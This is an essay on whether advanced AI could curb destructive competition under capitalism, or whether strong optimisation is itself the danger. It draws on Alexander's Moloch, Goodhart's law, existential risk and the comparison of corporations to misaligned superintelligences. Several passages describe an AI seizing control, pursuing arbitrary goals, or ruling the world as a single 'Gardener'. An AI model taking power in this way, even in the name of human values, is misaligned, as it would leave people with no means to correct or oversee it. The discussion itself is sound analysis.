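# Could AI save humanity from runaway capitalism, or is optimisation pressure itself the danger?

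## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Competition between companies has made much of the world richer. It also gives each company a reason to cut corners, such as by dumping waste in a river, when rivals could charge less by doing the same. Some writers on technology and philosophy believe that this pressure, if unchecked, will destroy what people value or humanity itself, and that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the best hope of stopping it. Others think AI is more likely than competition to cause a disaster.

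The hopeful view is that an AI far more capable than people, if it held human values, could stop competition from rewarding whoever sacrifices something valuable for an advantage. On this view, rivals who refuse the sacrifice lose, and human governments are too weak or too divided to prevent this everywhere. The essayist Scott Alexander made this case in 2014, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes his central proposal, which is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Alexander drew on, calls a world order with one such decision-maker at the top a singleton. Countercurrents' *Humanity's Last Battle* (2025), an opinion piece about ecological collapse, offers a more popular version, in which AI could turn economies away from endless growth because it has no ego, nationalism or economic self-interest. Unlike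 Alexander, it proposes decentralised AI rather than a single ruler.

Opponents argue that companies and states are building AI in the same competition that it would have to end, and have every reason to build AI that helps them win. They also hold that strong optimisation for any imperfect goal is dangerous, whether a market or a machine does the optimising. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a single AI were in charge and its goals were subtly wrong, no rival or backup would remain to catch the error. In *Earth A Status Report*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies to Alexander that competition is less destructive than Alexander fears and that a lone AI ruler would be the greater risk.

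### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose one, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even though people would go on living under it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that physics guarantees humanity will end at some point, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. A financial crash is not an existential catastrophe, and neither is a famine that kills millions. Anyone who calls competition an existential risk has to show that the damage would be close to total and that nobody could later undo it.

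An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Alexander's republished critique of free-market absolutism, gives the example of a man who sells his house to a careless wasp farmer. Buyer and seller are both content, but the wasps sting the neighbours. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), written for the International Monetary Fund, explains that such side effects are often tiny. They become a problem when they are large, because the price that buyer and seller agree on leaves out part of the cost.

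In a multipolar trap, each competitor can gain by sacrificing something they all value, but when they all do so, they all end up worse off. "Multipolar" means that there are several decision-makers and none is in charge of the others. GreaterWrong's *Moloch*, a reference entry named after Alexander's term for the force behind such traps, gives the example of scientists who spend more and more hours on grant applications to keep up with each other. The total funding stays the same, so they all lose research time and none gains money. A scientist who stopped would lose out to one who carried on, and if they all promised to limit their hours, each would do better by breaking the promise. Such a trap is a Nash equilibrium, which is game theorists' term for a situation where nobody can do better by changing course alone. It is a bad one because they would all do better if they changed course together.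 Some externalities affect only other people, as when a factory pollutes the village downwind, but in a trap the people who do the harm also suffer it.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process, such as a market, evolution or the training of a machine, selects for outcomes that score high on some measure. GreaterWrong's *Goodhart's Law* retells a Soviet story in which planners graded a factory on the number of shoes it produced, and the factory began making large numbers of tiny shoes. The count was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the wearable shoes the planners wanted. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the pressure in terms of keeping only the top-scoring fraction of candidates, where a smaller fraction means stronger pressure. Hiring anyone from the top half of a test is mild pressure, while hiring only the best scorer in a million is strong. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent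 Automated Research Systems* (2026) links the term to how aggressively an AI system searches for answers that its evaluator will rate highly.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once something optimises it hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that this does not happen to every proxy and that stronger optimisation does not always make results worse. Optimisation pressure is therefore not harmful by definition, and we need evidence to tell whether profit, or the training target of an AI, is one of the proxies that fail.

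Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. Suppose a company trains a video recommender to maximise viewing time, while its viewers would rather sleep than watch another clip. The recommender is misaligned with the viewers but may be fully aligned with the company, so it matters whose wishes count. An AI that faithfully served one competitor would be aligned with its owner and would intensify the competition. The hopeful position needs an AI aligned with people in general, which would be a different system to build and harder for a company to sell.

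A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. A system that outdid the best scientists, programmers, negotiators and generals at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do nothing else. Much of the dispute is about what a superintelligence would pursue, which the definition leaves open.

### Markets, capitalism and competition

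"Runaway capitalism" may refer to any of three problems, and solving one could leave the other two unsolved.

Markets are institutions in which people exchange goods and services, usually for money. They are far older than capitalism, so the economist William Jackson thinks their presence is a poor test of whether an economy is capitalist. He considers the markets for labour, property and finance the most distinctive of capitalism.

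Capitalism is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) opens by suggesting that no concept is more contested, then gives a common description: private owners hold the productive assets, hire workers for wages and produce for profit. Jahan and Mahmud's *What Is Capitalism?* treats the profit motive as the essential feature. In this report, capitalism means private ownership of productive assets and production for profit. Markets can exist without capitalism in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) mentions proposals for market socialism, in which firms still trade at prices but private investors do not own the capital. The same entry notes that large companies are internally organised as hierarchies, in which managers assign work without using prices, so even a capitalist economy is only partly a market.

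Competition is the broadest of the three. States compete in arms races and parties compete for votes. Trees in a forest compete for light, and each puts energy into a tall trunk that it would not need if its neighbours stayed short. Hanson traces competition back through four billion years of life on Earth, so markets are a very recent form of it.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, complains that those who fear an AI catastrophe avoid naming capitalism as a cause. Carrigan had watched the physicist Max Tegmark explain the race between AI companies by invoking Moloch, when political economy, or even ordinary economics, could explain why firms compete. The complaint is fair about companies, because who owns them and what their investors expect explain much of why they race, and a mythical name explains none of it.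 It has less force against rivalry between governments, since the Soviet Union abolished private capital and still kept up a nuclear arms race for forty years. If private ownership is the root of the trouble, a society could in principle change who owns what, but if the root is competition, a country that did so would still face its rivals.

"Runaway" here means growth and rivalry that no participant can stop alone, however fast the growth or greedy the participants. In Karl Marx's classic description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, owners who want to stay in business must pay the lowest wages the market allows, accumulate ever more capital and keep looking for machines that raise output. Kind-hearted owners face the same pressure as greedy ones. Competition in real markets is often weaker than this, and a company with few rivals can act on some scruples and still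 survive, so an economy can be more or less runaway. The definition also leaves room for a remedy, because participants who cannot stop alone might stop together, or something with power over them might stop them all.

### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's FAQ illustrates the mechanism with a numerical example. A lake holds 1,000 identical fish farms with different owners, and in clean water each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm produces waste, which costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month. A filter stops one farm's waste completely and costs $300 a month to run.

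If nobody filters, each farm loses $1,000 to the dirty water and earns nothing. If everybody filters, each earns $700. All the owners prefer the second outcome, but each controls only their own filter.

| Other farms without a filter | Monthly earnings with a filter | Monthly earnings without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $599 |
| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

The right-hand column is $299 higher in every row because switching a filter off saves its owner $300 and costs that owner $1 in dirtier water. The other 999 farms bear the remaining $999 of damage. So each time an owner makes this individually sensible choice, the farms together lose $700 a month.

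Suppose all the farms begin with filters running. One owner switches the filter off and earns $999, while the rest drop to $699. The others notice and follow. Once 301 farms have switched off, even the polluters earn $699, less than the $700 they had at the start, but none of them would gain by switching back on. More farms switch off until everyone earns zero. No owner can reverse this alone, because a single farm running its filter among 999 polluters would lose $299 a month.

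A voluntary pact fails for the same reason. Every owner wants the others to sign, but one who stays out while they do earns $999 a month. Dividing the lake into private plots does not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. An enforced rule would help. If running without a filter brings a $300 monthly fine, a lone polluter earns $699, a dollar less than by filtering. The difference is the same however many others pollute. Every farm therefore filters and earns $700, and if the rule works nobody pays the fine. Selfish owners would vote for it, since together they could spend up to $700,000 a month on inspectors and still be better off than with no rule.

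Merging the farms would also work. Each filter saves an owner $1 on every farm they own, so it pays for itself once they own more than 300. A single owner of the whole lake would filter every farm without any law, because that owner would bear all the damage. Alexander's Gardener applies this logic to the world, except that the fish farmers would first have to hand over their farms.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the 2014 essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that 95 per cent selfishness would be enough to change the outcome. It would not be enough in the lake example if 95 per cent selfishness means that an owner counts a dollar lost by someone else as five cents of their own. An owner would then count the harm from polluting as about $51, still far below the $300 saved. The owners would have to count each other's dollars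 at roughly 30 cents. Repeated dealings are a more promising basis for cooperation. If all the farms would abandon their filters for good as soon as one did, a cheat would gain $299 once and lose $700 in every later month. But that threat only works if a thousand owners can see one another's filters, and a single accidental breakdown could lead them all to stop filtering.

What happened to the lake has also happened to real fisheries. Slate Star Codex gives the example of the northern cod off Canada, where fishermen heard the warnings of collapse but kept fishing because competitors would take any cod they left in the water. The stock collapsed and the boats went out of business. According to the FAQ, other fisheries where governments set quotas have done much better.

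Those quotas depended on a government that had authority over every boat and could count the catch. Rival AI developers in different countries share no such government. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyses their race as the same kind of coordination failure, in which all would prefer restraint, or at least less wasteful spending, if the others could be held to it. It rates enforcement as extremely difficult even if the rivals dismiss the risk of catastrophe, because their beliefs don't change the technical obstacles to checking what a competitor is doing.

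## How competition could destroy what people value

The fish farmers lost their clean water but not their lives, and a law could have saved the lake. Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* draws a darker prediction from the same story. It argues that competition strips away one value after another, and that technology is weakening the four things that have slowed this down so far.

The essay's simplest case is an island of rats. The first arrivals have more food than they need and spend their spare time making art. They breed until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and after that some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend longer looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. The survivors are no better fed than their ancestors, because the island still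 supports only ten thousand.

The artless rats can take over with only a small advantage. If they begin as 1 per cent of the population and leave 2 per cent more surviving young than the others in each generation, they make up 99 per cent after about 460 generations. With a 10 per cent advantage it takes fewer than 100. But the advantage has to last, and the young have to inherit their parents' habits.

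Alexander finds the same pattern in farming, arms races and business. A garment maker who wants to pay workers more must charge more, and so loses orders to a rival who pays less. Whoever gives up a value first gains an advantage until the others do the same, which leaves them all level again but without that value. Then somebody finds another value to trade away. Alexander argues that in fierce competition this stops only when there is nothing left to trade. He expects weaker competition to produce waste instead, as when scientists keep using poor statistical methods because nobody gains by switching alone.

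### What holds competition back

Most people do not live like the rats, and Alexander has four explanations for this.

Alexander thinks competition has not yet destroyed what people value partly because resources are plentiful for now. He compares modern humanity to the first animals to reach a dead whale on the sea floor, which eat well until their descendants have finished it. In his view, production is so far ahead of population that people can spend time on art and philosophy without losing everything to those who don't.

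The limits of the human body also restrain competition. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work done. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who found that owners in the ancient world often paid their slaves wages and let them buy their freedom, because whipping is a poor way to get skilled work. Likewise, a sect that wants as many children as possible is limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes.

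Then there is the need to please people. Alexander imagines a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to Americans and would sacrifice anything for a slight edge over its rivals. It still has to grow coffee that Americans want to drink and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept, so its pursuit of profit does both groups some good. The essay then describes several ways for this to break down:

- A new pesticide raises the yield but makes coffee drinkers ill. They don't know about it and no regulator has caught up, so sales hold steady while their health gets worse.
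- A baby boom leaves five people competing for every job. The owner can cut wages and worsen conditions until the workers' bodies give out.
- Somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply. The owner no longer needs the workers at all.
- The plantation stands on the habitat of a rare bird, or on the burial ground of a tribe that neither works there nor buys the coffee. Their interests never affected the profits in the first place.

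Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. Testing and labelling would deal with the pesticide, and a union or a second employer would help the workers through the baby boom. The harms to the bird and the burial ground are externalities and need a law to prevent them. The robot is the hardest case because it takes away the power workers had from refusing to work, which had forced the owner to treat them decently. They would need to get a share of the profits another way, such as through taxes or part-ownership of the robot.

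Voters constrain politicians in a similar way, and that constraint can fail in similar ways. Alexander thinks shorter prison sentences would be better policy in the United States, but a politician who supports them risks losing office the first time a released prisoner kills someone.

Coordination is the last restraint and the one Alexander values most. It needs an agreement and some way to enforce it. Governments use laws and police, while guilds, religions and students who shun cheats do the same thing on a smaller scale. But the people who run these institutions compete for jobs, votes and prestige, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own.

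### How technology weakens the restraints

New technology gives competitors new ways to gain an advantage by sacrificing things people value. The steam engine made it profitable for many more businesses to fill the air with smoke, and the atom bomb gave countries a reason to worry about the size of their rivals' nuclear arsenals.

The limits of the body are the easiest to remove. Drugs can keep people awake, trackers can stop them running away, and robots need neither food nor sleep. Abundance could also disappear if minds ever run on computers. Alexander takes this idea from Bostrom and from Hanson, who has written about a future economy of emulated humans (software copies of human brains). These minds could copy themselves in moments, so a group willing to do so could fill all available hardware and return everyone to the scarcity of the rats' island.

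The need to please people fades as machines take over their work. People without wages cannot buy much, so businesses have no use for them as workers or customers. Later writers have developed this idea under the name "gradual disempowerment". People can still vote, but Alexander expects propaganda to improve faster than their resistance to it. The internet helps people coordinate, but it also supports markets that no government can trace or shut down. A superintelligence would have most of the power in the world, so no agreement among humans could bind it.

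Alexander expects this to end in one of two ways. A superintelligence might take over and pursue some arbitrary goal, or competing digital minds might remove every part of themselves that slows them down, perhaps including consciousness. The essay's remedy is a single AI ruler that shares human values.

I think the part about work is the strongest, since it follows from what the machines are for. The part about coordination is much weaker, because the essay gives little reason to think that technology helps cheats more than it helps inspectors. Satellites, for example, let governments count one another's missile silos, which nobody could do in 1914.

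### How fierce competition really is

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, objects that the garment maker example assumes the textbook case of perfect competition, in which so many sellers offer the same product that none can charge more than it costs to make. By definition, a company in such a market cannot afford to be generous, but real companies usually have some room to be. Ricón concludes that if factory owners could pay more and don't, the most likely reason is that they don't care very much about their workers. Coordination would not solve that problem, because it would lie in what the owners want. He adds that sweatshop wages, though low, are higher than those in other jobs nearby.

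Rivals can also agree to stop competing. Ricón gives the example of PayPal, where many staff were working 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's company X.com. In March 2000 the two companies agreed to merge on equal terms because both feared a financial crash. Makers of cathode-ray tubes, the bulky glass screens in old televisions, formed a cartel to shrink their dying industry in an orderly way. These companies escaped a competitive trap, although a cartel protects its members, usually at customers' expense.

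Ricón's best point is that people have foresight and evolution doesn't. The rats eat their way through the island's nuts because rats that hold back don't leave more descendants, and evolution couldn't prepare them for an approaching meteorite. People can see a shortage coming and prepare for it. Companies can learn from a competitor's mistake without going bankrupt, though they can copy a profitable abuse just as quickly.

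Human populations have not behaved like the rats either. As countries grew rich their birth rates fell, in many cases below two children per woman. Alexander considers the Quiverfull movement, Christians who try to have as many children as possible. They calculate that they could grow from 2 per cent of the population to half of it in three generations. But by the movement's own account, about 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that held for a couple with eight children, fewer than two would stay, too few to replace their parents, so the habit of having large families would not spread as it does among the rats.

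The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues more broadly in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that people who despair about competition assume it is perfect or soon will be, so that any sacrifice that brings an advantage must be made. But coffee is not routinely poisoned, most employers pay more than the legal minimum, and many families spend sensible amounts on housing. Foragers never died out completely. The United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little on their armies, which would be odd if they were in an arms race.

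Alexander could accept nearly all of this. The essay describes the present as a lucky interval in which the restraints still hold, so examples from the present cannot refute it. But they do make the argument depend on the claim that technology will bring real competition closer to the textbook kind. The evidence for that is mixed so far. Online price comparison puts pressure on shopkeepers, but the largest software companies have fewer serious rivals and higher profit margins than garment makers ever had, so they could give up some profit for the sake of their principles if they wanted to.

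### Loss or extinction

Even if Alexander is right about everything so far, humanity wouldn't necessarily die out, because the winners of a race to the bottom survive. Alexander's island ends up full of miserable rats, and when they run out of nuts, most of them starve and the cycle starts again.

Competition would cause extinction only if something else happened too. Humans might drop out of the race, leaving machines or digital minds to carry on without them, or the competitors might produce something that kills them all, as a tumour's fastest-growing cells can destroy the body they live in. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* discusses the first possibility at length but says little about the second. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom, asks anyone who predicts catastrophe to spell out the pathway to it, which is a fair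 thing to ask of Alexander.

Competition would be an existential risk, as defined earlier, if it caused permanent loss, but the harm it does can sometimes be reversed. Industrial competition put children to work in factories and mines, and many countries later passed laws that took them out. The losses Alexander describes become permanent only once people have lost the power to change the rules, which again depends on machines replacing them.

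Cremer and Kemp (2024) recommend that researchers study the risk of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which kinds of society are good. That separation would help here, because whether a world of efficient, artless workers has lost most of what matters is a question about values, unlike the biological question of whether a virus could kill everyone. Hanson, for one, does not regard a future of competing emulated humans as a nightmare.

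### Which extinction risks markets drive

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, writes about the second pathway, in which competitors build something lethal. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) examines more than 300 states over 5,000 years and calls any society organised into hierarchies in which some people dominate others a "Goliath". Kemp argues that removing individual threats is useless in the long run if nobody deals with what drives arms races. Diplomacy that began in the 1980s cut nuclear stockpiles by around 80 per cent, but they are growing again, and countries have started new races to develop algorithms and killer drones.

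Kemp disagrees with Alexander, who thinks business owners have no real choice. In Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp blames small, secretive groups "competing for profit and power", namely the fossil fuel industry, big tech and the military-industrial complex. The first two sell mainly to the public and the third to governments, so the role of markets varies from risk to risk.

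Climate change is the most market-driven of the main threats. Buyers and sellers of fuel leave most of the damage out of the price. Kemp estimates that the planet is warming ten times as fast as it did in the warming that set off the worst mass extinction on record, 252 million years ago, when 80 to 90 per cent of life died. Governments have made matters worse. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes how he joined a student delegation to the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen and watched Australia's negotiators talk until a debate on deforestation stalled. Governments can also use market pressure to cut emissions. Kristian Rönn, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, explains that about 90 per cent of a typical company's emissions come from its suppliers. When a large economy commits itself to net zero, its companies have to push suppliers in India and China to cut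 emissions too, but only for as long as the commitment lasts.

It is much less clear that warming could kill everyone. Kemp (2023) thinks "Is climate change an existential threat?" is the wrong question, and treats climate change as the most visible part of a wider ecological danger. For example, famine and mass migration could make war more likely, even if no heatwave threatened the whole species.

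Commercial and military motives both drive AI development. Companies build the most advanced systems and hope to make fortunes from them. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, compares their leaders with the nuclear strategists of the Cold War. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) describe economic competition, military power and the interests of a few technology companies as increasingly hard to separate. American and Chinese officials met in May 2026 to discuss the dangers. According to Kritski and Almeida, both governments recognise these dangers, but neither is prepared to slow down because each fears that the other would gain. This fear would remain even without the profit motive.

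Markets have less to do with engineered pathogens. A deadly disease would kill customers, so nobody could make much money from it, and the largest known biological weapons programme belonged to the Soviet Union, which ran it in secret after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. But companies do make the tools cheaper and easier to use. GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026) discusses cases in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, people used its models for potentially dangerous biological research. As with other externalities, a company that sells such a tool gets the revenue while others bear almost all of the risk, but here the stakes are unusually high.

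Nuclear war is almost entirely a matter for states. Arms manufacturers profit from the weapons and lobby for more, but governments order them and only governments can launch them. Kemp counts around 10,000 stockpiled warheads and at least a dozen occasions on which the world came close to using them. *We're all going to die?* describes the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who called the result "survival interdependence", meaning that each state's survival increasingly depends on what the others do. Even so, it is uncertain that a nuclear war would cause human extinction. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn estimated that a war with the Soviet Union might kill 160 million Americans and still leave most survivors able to lead normal and happy lives. Kahn's calm tone appalled readers, but a country can lose most of its people without humanity going extinct.

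Of the threats on the list, markets are most to blame for climate change and least to blame for nuclear war. Climate change is among the less likely to kill everyone directly. AI is the only one that combines strong commercial pressure with a direct route to extinction, so the argument that capitalism is an extinction risk depends heavily on AI.

### Whether ending capitalism would help

The Soviet Union's part in the nuclear arms race suggests that ending capitalism would not end rivalry. Kemp's evidence suggests the same. Bronze Age city-states had arms races thousands of years before capitalism, and according to Wismayer's account of Kemp's book, one aggressive city could push its neighbours into accepting strongmen of their own. Even a communist world government, with no rival states or private companies, would have officials and researchers competing for budgets and prestige, and some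 of them might rush a dangerous project to get ahead. Common ownership also doesn't protect third parties. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton, and most of the sea dried up.

Competition in general is the cause, but blaming it alone can make ownership seem irrelevant. Ownership matters because investors decide which technologies get money and how soon those investments must produce a return. Nobody knows how to abolish rivalry, but a government can change investors' incentives with taxes, liability laws or public ownership.

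Kemp would go further and make corporations and states pay for the damage they cause, limit personal wealth to $10 million, and let juries of randomly chosen citizens make big decisions. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists saw a small chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere, and Kemp is almost certain that a jury of 100 Americans would have refused to allow the test. Perhaps they would have, but Germany had surrendered by then and Japan was close to defeat, so the United States had little to lose by refusing. A jury that believed a rival was months from its own bomb would have faced the choice Alexander describes, and might well have voted for the test.

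Kemp also believes that hierarchies tend to promote people with high levels of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. If so, the two writers' views are more similar than they seem. Replacing the people at the top would do little good if competition for their jobs kept rewarding the same traits.

### Whether extinction is the default

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an essay posted online, makes a stronger claim than Alexander or Kemp. It argues that extinction is the default for any civilisation, with or without capitalism, nuclear weapons or AI. Its author admits that the full version of this claim could easily be wrong.

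The essay asks readers to imagine a monster asleep in the Pacific that will wake in about 200 years and kill everyone, unless humanity spends a large but affordable amount on stopping it. Everyone accepts the evidence, but the essay predicts that humanity will fail anyway. A leader who pays for the defence has less to spend on growth, soldiers or popular programmes, and so loses ground to one who doesn't, even if both care equally about the distant future. The author calls this effect extinctive pressure.

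Civilisations also can't easily learn from experience. Animals evolved immune systems because infections are common and usually survivable, so those with better defences left more young. Threats to a whole civilisation are rare, and the first may destroy it. Foresight doesn't help much either, because someone who correctly predicts an upheaval ten years ahead and spends money preparing for it may lose to short-sighted rivals before it arrives.

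If the chance of extinction were 1 per cent per century, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, 37 per cent of lasting 10,000, and 0.004 per cent of lasting 100,000. These figures assume that the risk never falls, so long-term survival depends on whether a civilisation can keep reducing it. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 98 per cent.

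The essay adds an argument about volatility. In a game where a stake grows by 50 per cent on heads and shrinks by 40 per cent on tails, the average stake grows by 5 per cent a round. Yet one head and one tail leave a player with 90 per cent of the original stake, and after 50 of each the player has about half a per cent left. A few very lucky players pull the average up. In the standard continuous version of the game, the long-run growth rate of a single player's stake is μ − ½σ², where μ is the average growth rate and σ² measures how much the results vary. Civilisation is like a single player, so large swings could ruin it even when its average prospects are good. The author concedes that, taken literally, this argument would doom every species that has ever lived, and concludes only that survival needs some strong mechanism to correct for bad shocks.

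Several readers thought such mechanisms exist. One pointed to the worldwide ban on CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Like the monster in the Pacific, ozone loss was a slow, global problem with a fairly cheap solution, and governments dealt with it. The same reader objected that the essay assumes almost perfect competition, no foresight, and competitors who can all end the world. States in such fierce competition would routinely use nuclear and biological weapons on each other, and would have prepared bunkers and vaccines against them. Preparing for a pandemic also helps in ordinary outbreaks, so caution is not always a disadvantage. The author accepted much of this but answered that a few threats without any warning signs would be enough.

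The author thinks the most serious objection is that almost any goal requires staying alive, so intelligent competitors should all want to protect the civilisation they depend on. The author replies that they may understand this and still leave others to protect it. The fish farmers had the same problem, and an enforced rule would have solved it. The ozone treaty suggests that states can sometimes agree on such a rule without a world government, at least when the cost is low.

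Another reader argued that tribes and nations whose members ruin one another tend to disappear, which teaches the rest to behave better. There are too few societies for natural selection to have much effect, but people can learn from a neighbour's collapse. Kemp's history describes many such collapses. The average state lasted 326 years, and its people usually survived its end. In the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent.

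That kind of learning needs a neighbour who survives. Kemp thinks the world has become a single Goliath, and told Carrington (2025), in *'Self-termination is most likely'*, that it will probably destroy itself. When a threat is global, people have to act on a warning, and sometimes they have. Kritski and Almeida credit the fear of nuclear catastrophe with building public support for arms control, although there has never been a full nuclear war. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown people what to be afraid of. One reader of *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* hopes for a similar warning from AI, a survivable disaster that frightens governments into action well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

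## Whether the market is itself a misaligned superintelligence

Some writers think people have lived for centuries with something like the coffee-picking robots and digital minds that Alexander imagines in the future. A large company can do what no individual could, measures its success in profit, and lobbies against laws that would restrain it. People fear a superintelligence with the wrong goal for much the same reasons. If the likeness is close, using AI to rescue humanity from the market would mean building a second dangerous system to control the first.

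### Where the comparison comes from

In 2017 Elon Musk gave the example of an AI that picks strawberries, keeps redesigning itself to do it better, and ends up destroying civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. That December, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technology companies already behave like this, because they chase market share whatever the damage and want to grow until they have no competitors left.

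Chiang thinks that both the imaginary AI and the real companies lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. The people who run companies have this ability, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it and learn to let the market decide what is good. Chiang concludes that technologists who fear superintelligence have imagined a monster with their own business habits, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon is a more urgent problem. He proposes only that companies rethink how they practise capitalism, not that they abandon it.

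One of the essay's complaints was that Facebook would not sell an ad-free version. Meta began selling one in Europe in 2023, much more because courts and regulators there had restricted its use of personal data than because of any insight on the company's part.

Later in December 2017, the novelist Charlie Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' conference in Leipzig. Stross pointed to a British law of 1844 that let anyone, for a fee, register a company as a legal person separate from its owners. Employees come and go like the cells of a body. Each company has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company that runs out of money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Stross compared this to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can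 reach into paperclips because it has no other goal.

Companies usually make money by doing their overt job, but sometimes they make more by changing the world around them. Car makers needed roads, fuel and favourable laws, so they paid lobbyists, and buses and trams lost out. Stross counts about 1.25 million road deaths a year among the side effects. Governments responded with rules on safety and exhaust fumes, and American deaths per mile driven have fallen by about three-quarters since 1970. But regulators often come from the industry they regulate and go easy on it, or they act too late. The European Union's rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies took effect in 2011, when companies could already track people without cookies.

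Stross blames much of the web's harm on the decision in the mid-1990s to fund it with advertising. Boing Boing (2017) also sees corporations as slow AIs but blames financial deregulation, which made growth their main aim. On that account, if readers had instead paid a fraction of a cent per page, companies would have manipulated them into paying more often, so changing the measure of success does little good while the pressure for growth remains.

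Other versions cover more than companies. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggested that the Singularity, a predicted moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, was over by 1918. In this account, it left behind two vast systems for processing information, the market and modern bureaucracy. Shalizi says they have a "drive" to expand but avoids the word "purpose", because they are not intelligent in any way that people would recognise. The political scientist Henry Farrell adds democracy to the list in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). The economist Brad DeLong calls all three "slow-AI" systems in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025).

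If bureaucracies also count as misaligned superintelligences, the comparison is no longer specific to capitalism. Soviet planners had no shareholders, yet they drained the Aral Sea. Governments have also killed far more people in wars than companies have, and governments stop companies from owning nuclear weapons.

### How far the likeness goes

The comparison gets much of its persuasiveness from switching between companies and markets. A company has leaders who can plan, but it also has rivals. The world market is far more powerful than any company, but nobody is in charge of it and it has no plan. The comparison is most frightening when it combines a company's ability to plan with a market's power. The East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army, perhaps came closest to having both, and the British government took its territory away in 1858.

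It is also hard to say what the single goal would be. Chiang emphasises market share, Stross emphasises revenue and most economists emphasise profit, and these can conflict. A shop that sold ten-dollar notes for nine dollars would have enormous revenue, but it would lose money on every sale and go bankrupt. Stross admits that real companies have several aims at once, including whatever their current boss wants. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, adds that executives may turn down a profitable plan for fear of legal trouble. The market as a whole does not even maximise profit, since fierce competition drives profits down.

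Companies outperform individuals at some tasks. Bostrom distinguishes three ways of being superintelligent: thinking faster, combining many minds, and thinking better. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website, companies come closest to the second, collective kind. They excel when managers can divide a job into pieces that one person can handle. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, but ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

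According to Arbital, a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion at the board game Go in 2010, because it would have played little better than its best player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet. Arbital argues that business strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners, so a company is often a worse strategist than its cleverest employee. Sometimes a company's share price drops as soon as it announces a plan, because investors can see a mistake that its managers missed.

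Hiring more people does not make any of them think faster, and no company could write an operating system in a minute. This limit gives everyone else time to react, though not always enough. By the time Europe's highest court ruled in 2017 that Uber was a taxi service, the company was eight years old and had spread around the world. A court would have little chance of reacting in time to an AI that thought thousands of times faster than a judge.

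Companies are also poor at improving their own thinking. Very few have tried internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers, according to Arbital. No company can redesign its managers' brains. But *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations, including their computers, are already intelligent optimisers. This argument grows stronger as AI does more of a company's work, since software is much easier to upgrade than staff.

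The most important difference is that companies are made of people. Tobacco companies sold a product that killed their customers, but their directors would surely have rejected a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. Staff can resign or talk to journalists. An act that benefits the company may also harm the person who carries it out. If a manager had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders would get most of the gain and the manager would go to prison. A paperclip maximiser has no such conflicts of interest. But the safeguard that staff provide weakens as machines replace them, and Stross observes that companies keep people only while software cannot do their jobs more efficiently.

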